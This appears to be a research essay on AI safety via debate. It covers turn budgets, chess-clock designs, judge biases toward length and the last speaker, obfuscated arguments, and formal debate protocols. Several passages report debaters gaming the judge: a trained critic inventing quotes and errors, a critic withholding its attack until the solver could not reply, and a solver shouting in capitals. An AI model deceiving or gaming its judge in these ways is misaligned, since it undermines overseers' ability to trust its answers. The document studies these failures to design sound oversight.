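In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) measured how much of each allowance went unused. Two copies of a small open model answered a question, criticised each other and revised their answers, and then a moderator gave a verdict. The copies did not have to defend opposite answers, so the setup was closer to the voting methods that are also called debate.

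Each debate was limited to 960 tokens in total. Each model had 192 tokens for its opening, 128 for its rebuttal and 64 for its closing, and the moderator had 192. Rebuttals used about 109 of their 128 tokens (about 85%), and closings used about 10 of their 64 (about 15%). On questions that required combining several facts, only 0.3% of debates used 90% or more of the total limit.

The ceiling on the total therefore hardly mattered, but the limit on rebuttals may have. With average use of 85%, some rebuttals probably ran out of space, while each closing left about 54 tokens unused. If each model had held one budget of 384 tokens, it could have used those 54 to write a 182-token rebuttal. An increment alone would not have allowed this, because the credit for the closing arrives only after the rebuttal is over, so the extra tokens have to come from the base budget.

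Longer rebuttals probably would not have produced better answers. Debates that ended in a wrong answer used a median of 547 tokens, 15% more than the 475 for those that ended in a right one, probably because the models went back and forth when they were unsure. Debate also did poorly against sampling three answers and taking a vote. On the multi-fact questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, but Ministral 3 8B scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting. On school arithmetic, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Much stronger models may make better use of longer rebuttals.

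| Study | Debaters | Judge | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | People and AI models without the story | 3 turns of 150 words |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People and eight AI models | 3 turns of 100 words |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People and AI models | 3 turns, with judge questions |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges* | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | A weaker model for each debater | An answer or a stance on it, then 2 speeches |
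| Kenton and colleagues | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50, 100 or 150 words for a critique or rebuttal |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B | A moderator | 192, 128 and 64 tokens |

Each word or token limit in the table applies to a single turn. None of the studies mentions carrying unused words or tokens into the next turn.

### Whether later turns help

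Saving words makes sense only if later turns can change the result for good reasons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and each then gave two speeches. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers.

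In those three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when the researchers removed the later speeches. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding a second independent adviser to argue for the answer did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems. Debate made no difference at any length in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it.

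Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse.

Kenton and colleagues found almost the reverse. A rebuttal made no difference with their standard judge, but it helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. A solver trained with a rebuttal under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained without a rebuttal under the standard judge. The critic had learned to invent quotes and errors, and the rebuttal let the solver object. But the solver also learned to answer in capital letters and to accuse the critic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better arguments.

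In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the tokens used for extra turns would be more useful for private reasoning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. To imitate training with less compute, the researchers then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest after the debate. The critique and the rebuttal each improved the chosen solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. For proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, the critique helped but the rebuttal made the results worse.

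The group then replaced the debate with extra reasoning, giving the solver as many additional tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra reasoning did better on the proofs. This is early evidence, from only 28 questions across three kinds of task, but it suggests that the right split between debate and reasoning depends on the task.

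Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* measured verdicts on answers that already existed, and its researchers warn that speeches with no effect on a verdict might still be useful in training. Arcadia Alignment and Kenton et al. measured how good the answers became when a solver had to defend them in a debate. A later turn could matter more in that setting, because the solver or the critic can learn from it.

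### Whether judges prefer longer arguments

AI judges have favoured longer arguments in several experiments. Khan and colleagues held a tournament in which debaters wrote 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo gave the longer arguments higher ratings. At first this made it hard to tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or just lengthened them. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic exploited the same preference and won almost every problem.

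The evidence on people is weaker. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate between two AI models about a detective story and chose the culprit. Making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The researchers also tested technical jargon, logical fallacies and an early framing of the case. Across all four tactics, there was a clear average shift of 8.6 points.

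The wordier side in that experiment also received an extra supporting reason, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. A judge who gives more credit for another reason is not necessarily making a mistake. The researchers also kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary long speech would probably have a smaller effect.

Longer arguments may also be harder for AI judges to assess. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments from an online debate site with rankings from a formal method that works out how arguments support and attack one another. With plain instructions, the models did best on the shortest arguments. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

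A judge who favors length gives debaters a reason to use every word they have, either as padding now or in a longer speech later. Equal budgets stop one side from writing more than its share, as the uncapped critic did, but a debater can still put most of its words into one very long speech. The experiments don't show whether judges react to the length of a single speech or to each side's total.

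### The first and the last speaker

A saved budget is most dangerous if the judge favours the last speaker. The evidence on whether judges do this is contradictory.

In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged competitive debates in which two teams open and two close. It always chose one of the closing teams, usually the one that spoke last. The researchers suggest that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without facing a reply. GPT-4 is an old model, so a newer judge may behave differently.

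*When Order Matters* (2026) found an advantage for the first speaker. One strong model and two weaker ones took turns discussing a question and decided the answer by majority vote. When the strong model went first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. But there was no outside judge. The first speaker could influence the weaker models before they had answered, which differs from persuading a judge who reads the whole transcript.

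The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also did better when the truthful side spoke first, by 22 percentage points. But the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could be due entirely to the stories where it went first being easier. The rules also barred new evidence from the final speeches, so the second speaker could not surprise anyone at the end.

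Kenton and colleagues mention another group's training runs in which the critic learned to win with false objections. In the longer debates, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic did this without saving words from earlier turns, so allowing it more words in the final turn could have made the tactic stronger.

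Researchers have two common ways to reduce these effects. The first is to swap the order. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped, and Carro and colleagues also swapped the order of the arguments. This averages out a preference for whichever argument comes first on the page, but it can't remove the advantage of replying to an opponent who has finished. The second is simultaneous turns, which remove that advantage because neither debater sees the other's latest speech while writing. Either debater can still make a new claim in the last round, when nobody can answer it, so simultaneous turns work best with a ban on new evidence at the end.

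### What fixed limits already prevent

Fixed limits on each turn handle some kinds of stalling well. Suppose Alice and Bob argue about the software update in three turns of 100 words each. Bob gains nothing from a filler turn, since it earns no credit and uses up one of his three turns. He also can't save words for his last turn. With a single budget of 300 words, he could write a total of 20 words in his first two turns and keep 280 for the third, but the fixed limit holds his third turn to 100.

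A limit of 100 words per turn only partly prevents draining. Bob can still fit ten false examples of ten words each into one turn. If Alice needs 30 words to answer each, she can answer only three in her turn. However, she gets another 100 words in the next round no matter how many she used. On a chess clock without an increment, answering all ten would use up her budget of 300 words and leave nothing for the rest of the debate.

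The drawback is that Alice can't use 200 words on the one point that needs them. Kenton and colleagues make much the same complaint about their own limits. If Alice put the most important part of her argument first, a judge would still benefit from it, and the evidence that one good critique provides most of the benefit suggests that this is often enough. It may not be enough for a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters.

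Researchers could test the difference by giving each side three turns of 100 words in half of the debates and 300 words to divide as it liked in the other half, with the same questions and judge. Comparing prompted models would take little compute but could make the flexible budget look safer than it is, because models that haven't been trained to win are unlikely to discover stalling. Training debaters under each rule would be more informative, because researchers could measure whether the judge's verdicts stayed reliable as the debaters learned to exploit the rule.

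## When refuting a claim costs more than making it

A clock that gives both sides the same budget works best if answering a claim costs about as much as making it. Let c be the cost of making a false claim and r the cost of refuting it, counting private reasoning as well as visible words. With a budget of B, Bob can make B/c false claims. If Alice has to answer all of them, then:

budget Alice needs = (r/c)·B

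Equal time budgets are enough only if refuting a claim takes no more time than making it (r/c ≤ 1). Increments and delays don't change this, because they give both sides the same extra time.

Bob's thirty examples take much longer to refute than to make, but Alice at least knows what is wrong with each of them. She is worse off when she knows his conclusion is false but can't find the mistake in his argument. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 when they tested debate with human debaters.

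### OpenAI's structured debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges who found the physics confusing to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, stall by pretending to misunderstand it, or change the subject by asking a new one.

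The team then tried a stricter format. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in no more than 250 characters, and get another 250 for objections to the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches the round limit. The judge decides mainly from the last round, which should concern something small.

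The short character limits made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning helped defend the claim under attack, and the honest one had too few characters to explain the switch.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answers accordingly. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater learns which claim to attack, and if they conflict, he can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until somebody quotes it. A clock would have to count it against one side's time, though, and if that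 were the side answering, its opponent could run down its clock by asking more questions.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to go back to an earlier round and replay from there. A losing debater could keep doing this to stop the debate from ever finishing, so the team relied on good faith.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes another way to stall. When a random draw decided which debater chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it got to choose, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could assess. Their solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. If neither debater is willing to accept the deduction, the debate ends. This resembles the version of Fischer's clock that subtracts time for every move, and it discourages filler turns for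 the same reason, but it doesn't help against a false argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### One false step in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but it has so many steps and so few errors that neither can say where it fails. They also describe how to make one.

Suppose the update is dangerous and Bob has to argue that it is safe. He picks a statement that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true, such as "the old payment module never sends an empty message". He then makes two claims:

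1. The module never sends an empty message.
2. If the module never sends an empty message, the update is safe.

Together the two claims imply his conclusion, so at least one must be false. If the statement about the module is true, the second claim is false. If the statement is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because formal logic treats an "if" claim with a false condition as true. Either way, exactly one claim is false, but Alice can't tell which.

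She challenges one of them, and Bob splits it into two new claims, using another statement that neither debater can settle. He can arrange the new claims so that a true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds, the full argument would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final steps, only one of which would be false.

Bob never has to write out the whole argument. He makes two claims in each round, or 20 in all. Alice has to guess which one to challenge every time, so her chance of reaching the false step is:

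(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

To be sure of finding the error, Alice may have to check nearly all the steps. If checking a step takes as long as making a claim, refuting the argument takes about 51 times as long as making it. With 20 rounds, Bob makes 40 claims, the argument has more than a million steps, and refuting it takes over 26,000 times as long as making it. Giving Alice ten times Bob's budget would not be enough in either case, and no fixed multiple would work for arguments of every length.

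In the blockchain disputes, Alice always knows which half contains the error because she has run the computation herself, but in an obfuscated argument she has no result of her own to compare with Bob's claims.

A less artificial example is RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. Bob can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but if Alice could always tell which one, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since Alice might persuade the judge that Bob has chosen a suspiciously hard way to argue. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they thought it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

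Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Alice says that Bob's argument must contain an error somewhere, but Bob can say the same about hers even when it is correct. The judge then sees the same dispute whether the argument under attack is correct or flawed.

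The problem is easier when more of the steps are false. If 64 of the 1,024 steps were false, a random choice in each round would lead Alice to one of them in about one debate in 16. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

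### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took the first approach. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the other points to a single step, and the judge looks only at that one. Their example is an AI system that drafts a law. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but under this protocol a person has to read only the disputed passage.

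If the underlying computation takes T steps, whichever side is honest needs on the order of T·log T steps. For a million steps, this is about 20 million before any constant factor. The dishonest side loses however long it computes. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

The proof assumes that the argument has a version that people can check and that is short enough to write out. It also assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. The debate still runs after training, without human judges, and users trust an answer if the opponent finds no flaw. Time limits would therefore matter in use as well as in training.

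People don't always agree, so the full protocol works with probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it expects 75% of people to see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters judge that study, and the reviewer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong answer, so the proof requires that if every estimate is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ, for some fixed K.

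The honest side's work then grows to about K²·T·log T. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, but it can still be huge. With K equal to one, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably work with far fewer.

A bigger difficulty is that an argument that is short for an AI system may be far too long in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Justifying one of its answers to a person might take as many steps as there are items in that data.

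Expanding only the disputed step makes a debate shorter, but it requires Alice to know which step to challenge. Suppose Bob's argument has 1,000 steps, and each one needs 1,000 smaller steps before a person can check it. Writing everything out takes a million steps, while writing the first 1,000 and expanding only the one Alice challenges takes 2,000. But Bob can hide an error among steps that neither of them can assess, so Alice won't know which one to challenge.

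The post suggests testing whether Bob can do what he claims. In the factoring example, Alice could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Bob about the product. If he says it has no factor in a range where she knows there is one, she has caught him with little work. This works only if she can produce a convincing problem along with its answer. For some problems based on cryptographic hashes, doing so is as hard as solving one from scratch.

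### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the honest side find the error. One debater, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to how far off the estimate was. The estimate is measured against the estimator's next set of probabilities, or against human judgement in the last round.

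Suppose Bob, the prover, offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Alice gives each a 10% chance of being false. Bob will probably choose a true one, so her estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If he hides an error the same way in the next round, she is off by about one point. Bob gains very little, even though Alice never found the false subclaim. Under the older rules, he would have won nine times out of ten by the end of the first round.

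When the prover is honest, it has to be able to answer its own subclaims correctly, and it can then win against an estimator with unlimited computing power. When the prover is dishonest, the proof limits how much it can compute and allows the honest estimator more. Up to a constant factor, the estimator needs at most this many steps, each of which may consult a system as capable as the prover:

q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η²

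Here q is the number of subclaims in a round, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the small extra reward that a dishonest prover may still gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this effort comparable to the prover's, but that is reasonable only if q is very small. The value of q·2^(3q) is 128 with two subclaims and over ten billion with the ten in the example.

The guarantee for an honest prover depends on stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. When ρ is small, scattered errors rarely matter. Even then, the reward that an honest prover can count on may be tiny, at 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, it is 1/4,096. To tell honest provers from dishonest ones, η has to be smaller than this reward, which multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more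 than 16 million.

The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. Nobody can use the proof's method to construct one, because it requires the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. If the estimator learned a less efficient strategy, a clock set according to the theorem could be too short.

The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by giving low probabilities. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol then gives no answer rather than a false one, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

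### Choosing a subclaim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can object that the argument depends too heavily on a few of them, and if the objection is correct, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, and the prover has to split it in the next round. The number of rounds is the depth, d. A human judge checks the subclaim that remains at the end.

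Suppose Bob says that the update is safe because most of 99 independent test reports support it, and he counts 66 in favour. If most reports don't in fact support it, at least 17 of his 66 must be wrong. Alice can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of choosing a wrong one.

The sensitivity, ρ, generalises this calculation. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 reports gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under four. If Bob had counted only 50 reports in favour, one error would overturn the majority, so each report would need a weight of one and ρ would be 50. If an argument needs all n of its steps, ρ is n.

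Alice picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the claim in a given round is false, her choice is also false with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds:

chance of catching a false answer in one run ≥ ρ⁻ᵈ

This holds whatever the prover does, including if it has unlimited computing power. An honest prover always wins if it can split the claim into subclaims that it can answer and that keep the sensitivity within the limit. In each run, its work is on the order of:

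d·(time to split a claim + q·time to answer a subclaim)

The honest opponent has to calculate the weights and make a random choice. It needs to know how the subclaims support the conclusion, but not which of them are false.

One run catches few errors, so the debate has to run many times. About ρᵈ·log n runs reduce the chance of missing a false answer to roughly 1/n, where n is the length of the question. If ρ = 4, d = 5 and n = 1,000, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/1,024, and about 7,070 runs reduce the risk of missing one to 1 in 1,000. With 99 subclaims in each round, an honest prover splits five claims and answers 495 subclaims per run. Over all the runs, that is about 3.5 million answers if it reuses none of them.

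That is a lot of work for one question, but checking every subclaim would take far more, since splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over five levels leads to about 9.5 billion final steps. Using three rounds instead of five would reduce the number of runs needed to about 440.

The protocol does not help Alice with the 1,024-step argument that has one false step. Each split in that argument has two subclaims, both of which must be true, so ρ is 2 and d is 10. The chance of catching the error is 2⁻¹⁰, the same as when she guessed.

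Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols can't do much better if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by requesting or predicting individual judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol with an error probability of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)·ρᵈ such judgements. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 922. This minimum applies to the judge and the honest opponent combined, so moving work from one to the other does not reduce it.

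### What this means for clocks

These proofs limit the honest side's work by requiring either a complete argument in checkable steps or splits that a few errors can't overturn. A clock alone imposes neither requirement, so it can stop Alice from searching for too long but can't make the error easier to find.

A clock that counted only visible words might not show that refuting a claim takes more work than making it. In the ten-round example, Alice writes ten short challenges and loses with most of her budget unused. If the clock also counted private reasoning, she would run out of time while looking for the false step. A Fischer increment wouldn't give her enough time, because ten more rounds add only ten more credits but multiply the number of steps by 1,024. The allowance from a delay clock would fall short at the same rate.

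Budgets can be much more useful once the rules fix the depth and the number of subclaims, because the organisers then know how many answers a prover has to give in each run, much as Optimism's designers know how many moves a dispute can take. They can set a budget by measuring how long an answer usually takes and adding a margin. The two sides may need different budgets. In the example with 99 subclaims, the prover gives 495 answers while its opponent makes five random choices, so an equal split would leave the prover short or give its opponent far more than it needs. Filler turns would also disappear, because every round has to move to a smaller claim.

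The budget also has to cover the whole series of runs. Enough time for one debate with ρ = 4 and d = 5 gives only a 1-in-1,024 chance of catching a false answer. In training, this might still give the prover some reason to be honest, since an honest prover never loses, but the developer would see a lie caught in only about one of every thousand debates about false answers.

A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test for debates about the best design or plan, where more thinking often turns up something better. The organisers could run the debate twice, giving extra resources to a different side each time. If the verdict changes, it depends on the budgets and they should not rely on it. The test would probably miss a hidden factor of RSA-2048, because no realistic amount of extra time would let either side find it.

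*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs in which a single AI system convinces the judge without an opponent. Such a system would have no opponent's clock to run down, but its proofs would still take time to produce and check.

### Where equal budgets are enough

Many false claims are easy to refute. To show how debate should work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the programmer traces the function step by step. Their disagreement narrows to which version of a software library the live system uses, which the judge can look up. The debate succeeds because the reviewer knows where the error is at every stage. An invented quotation or a test that fails is just as easy to expose.

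In the formal debate protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2026, Alice points to one wrong step in a calculation that Bob has written out. If the calculation has 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step and three more to check it. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but Alice only has to do the calculation herself and compare her results with Bob's. This takes about as much computation as Bob used, so equal time budgets are enough even if the clock counts private reasoning.

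It helps to divide the cost of refuting a claim into the cost of finding a flaw, f, and the cost of showing it to the judge, s. If the judge treats one serious flaw as decisive, Alice can win when:

f + s ≤ B

This doesn't depend on how many other false claims Bob makes. But if the judge expects an answer to every claim, the ratio r/c matters again. An obfuscated argument breaks the condition differently, because s is small but f is very large.

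It is unclear how often refuting a claim in an AI debate would take more reasoning than making it. Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics puzzles, and AI systems trained to win might find such arguments more or less often than people do. Developers could test this by running debates on questions with known answers and recording how much reasoning the honest side needs to find a decisive flaw. If the honest side regularly runs out of budget first, and a larger budget doesn't help, developers should change how debaters may build their arguments before they adjust the clock.

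## How chess engines and language models spend a budget

Chess engines have long played on two-sided clocks, and they usually avoid running out of time by using simple arithmetic. Language models keep to a budget much less reliably, and a clock would measure only part of their thinking.

### How engines divide the clock

An engine doesn't need to sense time passing. According to Mediocre Chess' *Time Management*, a guide for engine programmers, the standard protocols for engine games report both sides' remaining time after every move. The difficulty is that nobody knows how long the game will last, so the engine assumes a number of moves and divides its time among them. If R is the time left, N the assumed number of remaining moves and i the increment, a simple rule is:

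time for this move = R/N + i

Nilsson, in *Time management*, a 2021 thread on the TalkChess forum, describes an engine that uses this rule with N set to 50 and keeps back a tenth of a second for communication delays. With three minutes on the clock and a two-second increment, the first move gets 5.5 seconds. The player spends R/N + i and then gets i back, so the time on the clock falls by a fiftieth with each move. Ignoring the tenth of a second, a player who starts with B has this much left after n moves:

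time left = B·(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

If a chess engine spends a fiftieth of its remaining time on each move, three minutes shrink to about 66 seconds after 50 moves and 24 seconds after 100, assuming no increment. In a debate with a turn cap, a debater would not have to guess how many turns were left. With ten turns left, it could spend a tenth of its remaining budget, then a ninth of what remained, and so on, which gives every turn the same amount.

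Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, uses a more elaborate version. Its 2025 code adds about 50 future increments to the time on the clock, subtracts a little for delays, and spends a percentage of the total that rises as the game goes on. With three minutes plus two seconds a move, the total is 278 seconds and the first move gets 2.4% of it, or 6.6 seconds. Stockfish can adjust this during the search, up to a ceiling of about 44 seconds. Another cap limits the planned time to about 27% of what is on the clock. With less than about seven seconds left, the planned time is therefore shorter than the two-second increment, and the clock starts to gain time.

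Engines can still get into time trouble if a search takes longer than planned. They search one step deeper at a time, and each round takes roughly twice as long as the one before. In *VeryChess 0.3.0 release*, Sych describes an engine that used to start another round whenever any of the move's allowance remained. It used one and a half to four times as much time as intended, relied on its increment by about move 25 or 30, and sometimes lost on time. The 2026 version starts a round only if it predicts the round will finish within the allowance. On a three-minute clock, the median time left at move 40 rose from under a second to over a minute. A debater could make the same mistake by starting a line of reasoning without knowing how long it would take.

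An engine should sometimes spend more time on one move than on others. In a reply to Nilsson, the programmer H G Muller recommends giving an engine generous extra time when its planned move turns out to lose material, since there may still be a better one. Alice would also need extra time if she discovered halfway through the debate that her main test result was wrong, but a fixed limit on each turn would not allow it.

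Engine users also disagree about how much time to use early in a game. In *Stockfish time management* (2024), Peter Berger complained that Stockfish had used a quarter of its time on the first move of a game with two hours plus ten seconds a move. The 2025 code would allow almost 29 minutes for that move, or 24% of the clock. Rasmus Althoff defended using time early in general, because time left at the end is wasted and better early moves may already decide the game. Nobody in the discussion presented test games. The argument for using time early may be stronger in debate, where *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit.

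### Thinking on the opponent's time

With a two-sided clock, a player can still think while the opponent's time is running, which engine programmers call pondering. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pondering*, an engine can guess the opponent's next move and start searching for a reply. If the guess is right, the engine can move at once or use the time it saved to keep searching. If the guess is wrong, it has to restart the search. The programmer Robert Hyatt estimated in 2009 that about half of the guesses were right.

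If the clock charges Alice for U_A seconds and Bob for U_B, then:

Alice's possible thinking time = U_A + U_B

With equal base budgets and no increment, a side that ponders could think for up to twice its budget. An engine's clock is stopped while it ponders, so it can spend longer on its own moves, as a contributor to *Stockfish's Ponder option* points out. Stockfish allots 25% more time per move when pondering is on, which raises the 6.6 seconds in the example to 8.2. A player who uses pondering to reply quickly also leaves the opponent less time to ponder.

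Pondering makes waiting less attractive to Bob, since Alice can prepare while he stays silent, but it doesn't help her if midnight passes before the judge can rule. Debaters may also get more out of pondering than chess engines do. An engine's search is often useless if it guessed the opponent's move wrong, but if Alice checks the test reports while Bob is writing, her work can be useful whichever example he chooses.

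A language model normally generates nothing between requests, so organisers who run both debaters can prevent pondering (reasoning during the opponent's turn) or count it against a debater's budget. If separate companies run the debaters, either company could let its model ponder. The organisers could not detect this with a clock that measures seconds, and a token count would catch it only if the company reported those tokens honestly.

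### Capping a model's reasoning

The simplest way to limit a language model is to cap the total number of tokens it generates. OpenAI's cap covers both private reasoning and visible text, so a model that reaches it while still reasoning may return no answer. The company recommends that developers set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using its reasoning models. A base budget of 2,000 tokens may be plenty for Alice's visible argument, but if it also had to cover her reasoning, she might use it all before starting the argument.

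A less drastic method stops only the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model must answer with whatever it has worked out. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested this with reasoning limits from zero to 28,000 tokens, within a total of 32,000 for reasoning and answer. The forced stop controlled the length more directly than asking the model to be brief. In a debate, it would let Alice reply even if she had not finished thinking.

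*SubTokenTest* (2026) uses a version that also sets a minimum. If a model tries to stop reasoning too early, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue. This helps measure how accuracy changes with reasoning length, but in a debate it would waste tokens that an honest side could save for a harder point.

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) penalised reasoning that went beyond a soft budget. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy on paired decision problems to 52.9%. Without the penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of it was still unfinished at a hard limit of 4,096 tokens. With a soft budget of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth was unfinished. The penalty made overruns rarer but did not eliminate them, so a debate would still need a hard limit.

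### Settings offered to developers

AI companies now mostly let developers choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. Google let developers request between 128 and 32,768 reasoning tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but recommends settings such as "low" and "high" for Gemini 3 and later models. OpenAI has similar levels. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude's effort levels as "soft guidance", and the highest sets no limit on how deeply Claude thinks. These levels affect how much a model reasons, but none gives it a fixed budget for a whole debate.

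The closest thing to a chess clock is a trial feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which several recent models support, including Claude Fable 5.2. The developer sets a total number of tokens, and Claude sees a running count of how many are left as it works. The count covers reasoning, visible text, requests to use tools such as search, and the results of those requests.

In Anthropic's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check some software for security problems. It spends 5,000 on its first step, which leaves 95,000. The tool then returns 2,800 tokens of results, and Claude uses another 4,000, which leaves 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000. The developer's software sends the earlier messages again with each request, but they count against the budget only once.

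A debate clock should count only the tokens each debater generates, not the tokens they read. Otherwise, if Bob wrote 300 tokens, the clock would take 300 from his budget and another 300 from Alice's before she had started to think.

Claude's token budget is also only advisory. Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt, and only a separate hard cap on each request can cut Claude off. The minimum budget developers can set is 20,000 tokens. The budget covers Claude's response to a single user message, however many steps that takes, so debate organisers would need to keep their own record to carry a balance from one speech to the next.

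Anthropic suggests running typical tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting with a budget that would cover 99% of them. Debate organisers could do the same, but they should measure trained debaters facing a dishonest opponent, because friendly practice debates would probably understate token use.

### Keeping to a stated length

Asking a model to stay within a budget often doesn't work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two open Qwen3 models on school arithmetic problems, giving them a target number of reasoning tokens. The smaller model used 433 tokens when the target was 256 and 735 when it was 1,024. Both models tended towards a length that depended on the problem. Neither became more accurate with a larger target, presumably because the problems didn't need more reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* also found that an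 explicit token limit in the instructions could not reliably control the length.

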